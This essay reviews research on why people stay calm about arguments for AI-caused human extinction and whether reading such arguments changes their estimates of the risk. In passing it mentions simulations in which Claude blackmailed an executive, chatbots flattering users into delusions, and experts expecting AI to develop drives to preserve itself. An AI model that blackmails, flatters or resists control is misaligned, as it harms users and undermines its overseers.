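Schubert and colleagues included the zebra and sterilisation scenarios to make people focus less on immediate suffering. Both seemed to do this, although the effect of sterilisation wasn't statistically significant in the American sample. They conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and often forget about the future. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

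Forgetting can't fully explain these answers. Half the British participants who read the reminder still thought the first difference was greater, and the version with the highest percentages described a future without war, crime or depression. Many people may not believe that the loss of future generations outweighs billions of deaths, which is a respectable position in ethics. The last column of the table describes only 65 people, whom the researchers found through a newsletter and social media groups. Some had probably seen Parfit's argument before, so we can't tell whether their view of extinction led them to the cause or the other way round.

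A person who thinks extinction is only slightly worse than the death of 80% of humanity should still be appalled by it, so none of this explains why the actuary feels nothing. People also don't seem to underrate how severe an AI catastrophe would be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports that US voters and AI experts both rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely than other risks from AI but much higher in impact.

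The surveys in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the actuary's state of mind. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of people said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century, and the median Chinese participant estimated 15%. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

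Yet when Americans ranked eight issues by how important it was for society to deal with them, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. So extinction had low salience, even though people thought it was bad and fairly likely. Its rankings also varied more than those of any other issue, so one group probably put it near the top and another near the bottom.

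People's answers depended on whether they had to make a comparison. In a separate survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The same people then said how likely extinction would have to be to deserve that status. Their median answer was 30%, six times their median estimate of the actual risk.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. They designed the first to counter scope insensitivity. Half the participants began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't significantly change how people would divide limited resources between extinction and problems such as homelessness. In the second experiment,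 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. The training had no effect on their priorities either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

These results count against the idea that people would care more about extinction if they did the calculations. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, and that some people may care more about relieving present suffering than about protecting the future. Others may doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk. Any of these could be a sensible reason to put healthcare first, so someone who does so isn't necessarily numb. The surveys date from 2022 to 2024, before the warnings of September 2026, and covered extinction from any cause.

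### Distance in time and experience

Many people think an AI catastrophe is far off, if it happens at all, and fear grows as a danger gets closer. In the electric-shock experiments, volunteers who expected a shock in three minutes had faster heart rates than those who expected one in twelve. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a study in which students were offered a dollar to tell a joke to their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out when the time came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds.

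Those delays were minutes or days, and the extinction argument is about years or decades. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey by Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, that tested delays of that length. In March 2024, the researchers told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Losing a job is very different from extinction, but if distance in time were a major reason for people's calm, a 34-year difference should have had some effect.

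Psychologists often explain distance with construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or happening to somebody else. AI extinction could be distant in several of these ways at once. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* tested the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, the effect was only 0.08 standard deviations. If we picked one person who had thought about the distant future and one who had thought about the near future, the first would be the more abstract thinker only about 52% of the time. The theory is about abstraction, so even a large effect wouldn't have shown that people feel less about distant things.

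*From Catastrophic to Concrete* emphasises a different kind of distance. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so the danger has no connection to anything in a reader's own life. The paper bases this on the self-reference effect, which it describes as a tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. But that effect concerns memory, and someone can remember the extinction argument perfectly and feel nothing about it.

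Research on insurance offers better support. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to buy cover, even after controlling for how likely they think another disaster is. Experience therefore seems to influence people in ways that their estimate of the risk doesn't capture. Nuclear war looks like a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* mobilised people against a catastrophe that had never happened. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* replies that the film's audience knew about Hiroshima, and that many people at the time remembered cities burning in the Second World War. That is plausible, but it makes the role of experience harder to test, because almost any danger resembles something that somebody has been through.

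It is also hard to tell whether readers are unmoved because the risk seems far off or because they doubt it will happen. The University of Zurich reports that participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were much more worried about AI's present risks than about future catastrophes. They also thought the catastrophes were less likely, which alone may explain why they worried less about them.

### Underestimating exponential growth

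People consistently underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. Someone who sees it grow by 1 in the first year and expects it to grow by 1 every year will guess 11. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites experiments on this going back to 1975 and says that even highly educated people make the mistake, including people who know about it.

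The paper applies this to the idea that AI systems will help build better AI systems, so progress keeps speeding up. Readers with no feel for such growth will find scenarios like *AI 2027*, a 2025 story about a rapid AI takeoff, unrealistic and therefore easy to dismiss. People who get stuck on the third step of the argument, where AI overtakes people, may well lack this feel for growth.

This explanation doesn't help much with the actuary, who has already accepted that step. Participants in Menon and Zhang's survey didn't need to extrapolate, because they read the year in which the technology would arrive, yet an early date still didn't alarm them. The explanation also assumes that AI progress will be exponential or faster. If progress slows, the people who imagined a straight line will have been right to find the scenario unrealistic.

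### Avoiding thoughts of death

People may also feel nothing because they are protecting themselves. According to terror management theory, people cope with the knowledge that they will die by holding on to their culture's view of the world and their own sense of worth. When something reminds them of death, a state psychologists call mortality salience, they defend both more strongly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will trigger the same defences, and that most people will dismiss it, though it may catch their attention at first.

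The paper also conjectures that people who work on AI safety expect early warnings to move everyone else because those warnings moved them to act. But they may be unusually able to take in a message about death and still function, while much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it. The paper presents this as a question for further research and does not measure how well either group tolerates thoughts of death.

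Evidence for the theory has weakened over the past decade. In a classic 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had been asked to reflect on their own deaths preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes an attempt to repeat this in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that incorporated detailed advice from several of the original researchers, and the others worked only from the published description. Neither group of laboratories found the effect.

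One of the original researchers had objected that the laboratories collected their data around the 2016 presidential election, when Americans may have had unusual feelings about essays on America. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports further failures. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concludes that some reflect real effects but many individual results may be spurious. It advises researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, meaning that reminders of death would account for about 3% of the differences between people's responses.

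The first part of the theory has better support. *Registered Replication Report* describes a study by 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants, which confirmed that reminders of death bring thoughts of death to mind. But researchers have struggled to reproduce the defensive reaction that is supposed to follow, and the argument about AI messages depends on that reaction.

*Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) tested something close to extinction. In the first of its five unsuccessful studies, 55 people wrote about their own deaths, 47 wrote about all human life suddenly ending, and others wrote about losing their friends and family or about dental pain. Participants then rated an anti-American essay and set bail for someone accused of prostitution, both common measures of how strongly people defend their values. On neither measure did the people who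 wrote about the end of humanity differ significantly from those who wrote about dental pain. A later analysis that took age into account found that the end-of-humanity group judged the essay's writer more harshly than the people who had written about their own deaths, but with so few participants and so many analyses, that could easily be chance.

Even a reliable effect on essays about America wouldn't show that people suppress their feelings about AI. Many Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, which would be odd if people couldn't engage with the idea of everyone dying. Some people surely do push the thought away. PauseAI observes that people often become afraid only after thinking about the subject for a long time. This might be because their denial wears off, or just because a complicated argument takes a long time to understand. People in AI safety may differ from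 the public in what they believe and value. Most of the existential-risk group in Schubert and colleagues' study found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, which could explain their commitment even if they tolerate thoughts of death no better than anyone else.

### Science fiction

Most people saw a machine takeover in a film long before they heard an argument that one could happen. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI, but warns that their killer robots and heroes can also make the whole subject seem to belong with supervillains. PauseAI thinks the endings are the problem. In most stories, the machine makes a foolish mistake and the hero wins, so audiences learn to expect a fight that people can win.

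Others think fiction has the opposite effect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the claim that a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step. If so, fiction has made people more afraid of AI than the evidence justifies.

Both could be true of different people, or even of the same person. Someone who grew up with *The Terminator* might find a takeover easy to imagine but hard to take seriously. An explanation that accounts for both fear and indifference needs evidence about when each occurs, but neither *From Catastrophic to Concrete* nor PauseAI offers an experiment. Researchers could run a simple one by reminding half the participants of a film before they read the extinction argument, then asking everyone how likely they thought extinction was and how they felt about it.

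### Which explanations have evidence from extinction itself

Few of these ideas have had a test that involved AI catastrophe, and several come entirely from research on other subjects.

| Subject of the research | Explanations |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe or AI risk | Vividness, in the test of AI risk stories; judgments of severity, in the survey of US voters and experts |
| Extinction from any cause | Neglect of the long-term future, in Schubert and colleagues' study; numbing to large numbers, in Coleman and colleagues' city experiment; defences against thoughts of death, in one small study by Treger and colleagues |
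| Other subjects only | Insensitivity to probability (electric shocks); distance in time (shocks, jokes and jobs); the self-reference effect (memory); exponential growth bias (growth problems) |
| No experiment | The association with science fiction; the conjecture about people in AI safety |

The explanation that best fits the actuary is that feelings depend on what a person can picture and hardly at all on the odds. If it is right, someone can accept every step of the argument, hold a high p(doom) and feel nothing, whereas exponential growth bias and the affect heuristic mostly explain why people would reject the argument. However, its strongest evidence comes from people waiting for an electric shock, who knew exactly what they feared.

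## Is it a mistake to be unmoved?

We can know why people stay calm without knowing whether they should. Most of the debate over that second question is about belief, specifically whether someone who hears the extinction argument and barely changes their mind has reasoned badly.

### Finding a weak step

The simplest defence of being unmoved is that the reader thought about the argument and found something wrong with it. One bad step is enough, since a reader who gives that step a 1% chance of being true can't give the whole argument more than 1%.

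The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this kind of objection for years. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". He particularly doubts the third step, in which AI becomes much better than people at the things that bring power. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that intelligence isn't a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines. He also thinks an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

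Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answers this in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, just as a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "bigger" can be vague. He also reminds Pinker that in 2023, when AI models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

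Pinker's doubt about AI's capabilities, like others of its kind, has held up badly. A reader who was calm in 2023 only because AI seemed too weak to be dangerous should now have either another objection or a higher estimate of the risk. Doubts that AI systems will have the wrong goals or fight people for control have not been tested as clearly.

### Arguments that readers cannot check

Many readers couldn't find the weak step in the argument even if there was one. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen explains that he set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the danger but needed several months. Following smart people doesn't help much either, because some take the claim seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense, as the journalist Jesse Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary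 Cacophony*.

Alexander himself wrote the best-known defence of readers who give up at this point, the 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (reposted in 2019). When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed perfect to him. Then the rebuttals convinced him completely, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

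Alexander calls this state "epistemic learned helplessness", in which a person doesn't try to judge an argument because they know they would probably get it wrong. He thinks most people are right to react this way to strange ideas, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He similarly defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, because so many of those studies are wrong. Even very clever people react this way to some arguments. Alexander has never heard a coherent rebuttal of the argument that we live in a computer simulation, but he has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

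How far an argument should move a reader depends on how much more likely it is to sound convincing if its conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader starts with a p(doom) of 1%, and thinks the extinction argument would have a 90% chance of sounding convincing if the danger was real and a 30% chance if it wasn't. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 10, and the argument would sound convincing in 9 of those. It would also sound convincing in 297 of the 990 cases where the danger wasn't real. The reader would therefore find the argument convincing in 306 cases, and the danger would be real in 9 of them, so a convincing argument should raise the reader's p(doom) to about 3%. If the argument sounded weak, the reader's p(doom) should fall to about 0.14%.

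In Velikovsky's case, Alexander thought false arguments sounded just as good as true ones. In that case, how good an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true, and the reader should stay at 1%.

The 30% may also be too low, because readers don't meet a random sample of arguments. Advocates repeat the versions that persuade people and drop the rest. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised this objection to the case for AI risk. Suppose advocates try ten versions, each with a 30% chance of sounding convincing even if the danger isn't real. The chance that at least one will sound convincing is 97%, so a reader who hears only that one learns almost nothing from it. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because versions of one argument tend to succeed or fail together. Sceptics also repeat their most persuasive arguments, and a fair-minded reader should discount those too.

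A reader who ends up at 3% has reason to worry. A 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and hardly anyone would board a plane that had a 3% chance of crashing. A reader who ignored the argument would still have the 1% they started with. Alexander says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a pseudohistorian was right, but his mathematics only justifies keeping his earlier estimate, which needn't be zero. The starting figure therefore matters more here than the argument. Someone who began at one in a million would end up at about three in a million, and could reasonably ignore the risk.

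A layperson would naturally take a starting figure from experts, as Alexander did with ancient history. Scholars were united against Velikovsky, but hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so it is hard to defer to them and arrive at one in a million. Alexander also doesn't seem to count AI among the subjects on which he ignores arguments. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three.

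### Expecting to be alarmed later

Joe Carlsmith thinks many people who are calm about AI risk are making a mistake they could catch in advance. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he describes how many people become more worried after trying a newly released AI model. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected it to be that good, they should have been that worried already.

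A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a reader expects that in a few years their p(doom) will be either 20% or 2%, and thinks the two are equally likely. Their p(doom) should now be 11%, halfway between. If they say 2% because nothing alarming has happened yet, they are ignoring the equal chance that they will end up at 20%.

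People can still know which way their opinion will probably move. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". They would put p(doom) at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. That estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero.

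It follows that nobody should give their estimate more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. This is very demanding for people with extreme views. Carlsmith gives the example of Thorstad, who once put the chance of doom at about one in five million and later said even that was too high. Anyone with that estimate has to be at least 99.99% sure they will never see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can give themselves at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

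Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave an estimate of 5%, alongside a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2070. Together, these implied that if he ever encountered such machines, he would put the chance of everything being fine at 92%. When he imagined encountering them, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

One objection is that later fear may not deserve trust. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a flying phobia who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate now, because they won't have learned anything new about planes. Carlsmith trusts his future self more on AI, because he will have seen more of it by then, but he admits this is a judgment call. So a reader who thinks a slick demonstration would scare them more than it should can keep a low estimate without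 contradicting themselves.

Growing worry doesn't always reveal a mistake, either. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's chance of dying is 8%. There will probably be no sign, and the chance will then rise to 10%, even though the passenger expects to survive. A person who thinks powerful AI is likely to arrive and likely to turn out fine could be in the same position. But a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% when no sign appears can't have believed their original numbers.

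GPT-6 has since arrived, and some people who expected it to frighten them will have found that it doesn't. Carlsmith anticipated this. When a machine does something that once sounded terrifying, the daily life of the person watching is still the same, so it hardly feels like what they had dreaded. That may be just habituation, but he thinks it can also be a sign that the earlier fear was too strong. A drop in fear must count as evidence if a rise would have.

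Carlsmith's rule applies only to estimates. The actuary can expect to be terrified one day and still keep an estimate of 20%, and feeling nothing until then doesn't break any rule of probability.

### How each side explains the other

Both camps also have psychological explanations for why the other disagrees. People who worry about AI often put scepticism down to denial, because the idea is too awful to face, or to self-interest, because people who build AI would have to question their careers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares it to other kinds of scientific scepticism, analyses its root causes and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Barnett and colleagues published their critique of the extinction argument on the website of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in those critics being wrong.

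Sceptics have more explanations for the alarm. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Ng says that some companies exaggerate the danger to burden their competitors with regulation or to excite investors. The blog post *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* blames fame and status, and claims that prominent worriers mistook attention for proof that they were right. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth that AI is dangerous because the men who make it are geniuses. Robbins (2026) says in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that the end of the world is an obsession of elites and that most people have bigger problems.

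The historical version is more substantial. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces popular fears that technology will destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War, when writers and statesmen expected ever more powerful weapons to do so. Later generations feared nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming, and civilisation has survived. Palladium takes this to suggest that people want such predictions far more often than disasters happen.

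This is a fair reason to start with a low estimate, though it applies better to collapse than to extinction. Survivors of a collapse could have recorded that the prediction was right, but nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Palladium also accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the general trend.

Both sets of explanations involve money. Ng thinks companies profit from talking the danger up, while people who worry about extinction think people in the industry profit from playing it down. Because the same motive can explain either opinion, we can't use it to decide which one is right.

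Explanations like these also make people angry. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026, and accused him of saying, or of promoting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid or have unconventional lifestyles. Pinker apologised for any offence in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but denied having called him names and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander then answered Pinker's arguments one by one, but also called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

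Suppose we discover that an engineer would call AI safe whether or not it was. The engineer's opinion, like Velikovsky's book, then carries no information, so we should return to what we thought before we heard it, not conclude that AI is dangerous. Knowing people's motives still helps readers who can't check the argument decide whom to trust, but it has no bearing on whether any of the six steps is true.

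### Two worldviews

Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist with training in philosophy, usually finds it easy to tell whether an argument or its counterargument is stronger. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Samuel (2025) describes failing to do this with AI. She found Yudkowsky and Soares's book compelling, but then felt the same about writers who see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. She compares the experience to seeing the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck, but never both at once.

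Samuel concludes that the two sides have different worldviews, each made of basic assumptions, values, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions. These parts support one another, so a faulty assumption can be hard to spot from outside, and the whole story can look more plausible than it is. One of her examples could fit both worldviews. Chatbots have flattered some users into delusions, and kept flattering people after companies tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows that developers can't control what they make. Someone who thinks of AI as normal technology could see a product defect of the kind that research and regulation usually fix.

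This may be why some readers are unmoved but can't name a bad step in the argument. They bring different assumptions to it, so no part of it persuades them. But the drawing is an imperfect comparison, because there is no right answer about whether it shows a rabbit. AI either will or won't kill everyone, and one of the worldviews will fit what happens much better than the other. Carlsmith's rule offers a way to test how firmly people hold these worldviews. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5%, so by this rule he should see at most a one in ten chance of ever dropping to 95%.

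Severin Field found a similar split among specialists. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academic researchers, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. The answers fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, and others seeing it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. Those who saw AI as a tool knew less about AI safety, and the most worried experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

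The experts were less divided than this makes them sound. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The 77% may be too high for the field as a whole, because experts already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply.

Field suspects that the first group is sceptical mainly because it doesn't know the research, but the evidence for this is weak. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. According to the paper's summary, 21% had heard of the concept, though that figure includes only those who knew it well or fairly well; 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.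 Of those who knew it, 29% still expected future AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

Field also gave each participant a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and their views hardly changed. Field sees this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

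### What a feeling is evidence of

Alexander's test for arguments also works for feelings, if we ask whether we would feel the same whether or not the danger was real. People who are calm about AI extinction mostly would, because feelings depend on what a person can picture and hardly respond to the odds. Carlsmith took the argument seriously for years without feeling much. He once asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre where he worked, how to imagine AI killing people, and the reply was "whirling knives". He quotes a remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. People also don't feel, for most of their lives, that they are going to die, and the absence of that feeling is no evidence that they won't.

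Being frightened is no better a guide to the risk than being unmoved. A nurse who lies awake over a 2% chance of extinction would probably lie awake over a 20% chance too, and a well-made film can frighten people without making the events it shows any more likely.

Feelings can change even when a person has learned nothing new. A friend told Carlsmith that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he didn't doubt it. Months later, in April 2023, he saw a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated world and held a Valentine's Day party, and he suddenly felt that he might be living in a simulation himself.

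Gut feelings deserve more trust when they come from experience. A nurse who senses that something is wrong with a patient has seen hundreds of patients and found out what happened to them. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI takeovers, so readers' gut feelings about them, whether calm or frightened, aren't based on past cases.

A feeling is better evidence about the person who has it than about whether the argument is right. Carlsmith advises people who say they believe something, but don't feel or act as if they do, to ask themselves why. They may have a doubt they haven't put into words, or they may believe the argument and not be frightened. To find out which, they could give each of the six steps a probability and multiply them together. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but gets only 2% by multiplying probably doubts one of the steps, and the one with the lowest probability is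 a good place to look.

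## Does reading an argument for AI extinction change people's minds?

When researchers ask people for their p(doom), show them an argument for AI extinction and then ask again, most people give the same answer twice. The rest raise their estimate more often than they lower it. The average has risen by one to eleven percentage points, depending on the study.

Some of that rise may not be persuasion. Participants who guess what the researcher hopes to find may answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, can also raise or lower answers regardless of the argument's quality.

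### Short arguments

In 2024, AI Impacts tested short arguments in four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each participant gave a p(doom), read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a p(doom) again. Ten of the eleven arguments were real. The eleventh was a control. The pollsters introduced it as another argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

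In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. These results are only weak evidence that the arguments worked at all. Of the 500 participants, roughly 100 went up and 75 went down. If everyone who changed their estimate had tossed a coin to decide the direction, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time.

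How people gave their answers also affected the results. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because buttons for very small risks made low answers look normal.

Two of the real arguments raised p(doom) less than the one about music did, yet participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. A commenter on AI Impacts' results pointed out that it is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music. People who rated it highly may have been judging how well it supports that claim, rather than how well it supports a risk of extinction, as the pollsters intended.

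The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, although advocates often use it. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but their own estimates started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. More than half were therefore already above the experts' figure, and anchoring could have pulled their estimates down towards it. This needn't be a bias, because people who learn that specialists think a risk is smaller than they do have a decent reason to lower their estimates.

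A small outreach pilot hints that the number was the problem. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people in the United States one of four short texts, including one on expert opinion that also mentioned a 5% chance of catastrophe. Wilson asked whether the text had made them more concerned but didn't ask for a probability, so there was no estimate for the 5% to lower. This time the expert text ranked second of the four. But the differences between the texts were not statistically significant, and Wilson's expert text also contained a lot of other material, such as a list of famous people who had called for a pause.

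AI Impacts originally listed counterarguments under each argument. For example, below the argument that nobody understands how AI systems work, participants read that people have long used and improved biological products without fully understanding them. In that first poll, 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

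Only 40 people took part in the first poll, but a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 would happen by chance about 1% of the time. So the clearest effect in the project came from the objections. Lowering readers' p(doom) isn't necessarily a failure, since they may have found the objections good. Whichever side speaks last may also have an advantage. One commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, but admitted that this might reverse the result again.

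The arguments that raised p(doom) most were about people misusing AI's power, AI making dangerous technologies available, and events moving too fast to steer. Arguments about AI systems turning against people raised it less. Each argument had only about 45 readers in the main poll, so the exact order means little.

### Articles and videos

A few sentences may be too little to change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages to read. The researchers, from New York University and Boston University, recruited Americans with no background in computer science, tested them on what they had read and kept the 815 who passed. Of these, 97 had read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", which contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks,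 a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. The others read neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend films and products.

The Doomsday readers' view of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to two in five of them moving one step towards "mostly negative". Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Both measures rose slightly in the neutral groups.

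Hou and colleagues judged these changes with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are if the reading had an effect than if it had none. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for AI's impact on society and about 37 for safety testing. Bayes factors this large mean we can be very sure that opinions changed, but not that they changed a lot.

For loss of human control, the outcome closest to the extinction argument, the Bayes factor was 0.68, within the range that Hou and colleagues treat as inconclusive (one third to 3). But this result probably understates the packet's effect, because participants answered different questions before and after they read it. The earlier questions included whether AI can influence people's opinions, which hardly anyone would deny. The later ones included whether people may one day be unable to turn advanced AI off. We would expect less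 agreement with the later questions whatever people had read in between.

Agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the neutral groups, but by only 0.14 among the Doomsday readers. All five groups had started within 0.06 points of one another, but the Doomsday readers finished at 3.07 and the others between 2.44 and 2.88. Because the readers were assigned their texts at random, the warnings probably did make people more inclined to believe that humans could lose control than they would otherwise have been. The researchers' test could not detect this because it compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

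The packet also covered misinformation and a chatbot that posted offensive tweets, so readers could think worse of AI without thinking extinction was more likely. The survey had no question about how likely they thought extinction was.

The Doomsday packet was a side test to check that a single reading could change opinions at all. The main experiment tested humanlike language, which some critics think misleads the public about what AI is. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each neutral packet. In one they wrote that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured the wording having no effect, and for the other it was inconclusive. For loss of control, the results were about seven times more probable if the wording had no effect than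 if it had one.

Writers can probably worry a little less about whether saying a model "wants" something will affect readers' opinions. But the experiment tested only neutral texts, in a single sitting. Nobody rewrote the Doomsday packet in plainer language, so we don't know whether humanlike wording makes a warning more alarming.

Real news items have changed p(doom) more than AI Impacts' short arguments did. Georgiadis's *Paper summary* describes a study for the Existential Risk Observatory in which 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles. *AI x-risk in the news* reports a further round, in which the average rise ranged from about 4 points for the weakest items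 to 11 for an article by Yudkowsky in Time.

Longer and more vivid material may be more persuasive. A commenter on Georgiadis's study thought the longer news items had bigger effects, though nobody had checked. But the study had no control group, and participants who are asked the same question again right after watching a news item about AI wiping out humanity can easily guess that the study is testing whether the item changed their minds.

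### A live audience

The largest changes among newcomers come from a public event. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report that the average p(doom) of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed in the same range for 54.

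The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This makes the change look larger than it was, because with only seven possible answers, the median couldn't move by a small amount.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Had heard or read about the argument before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
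| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

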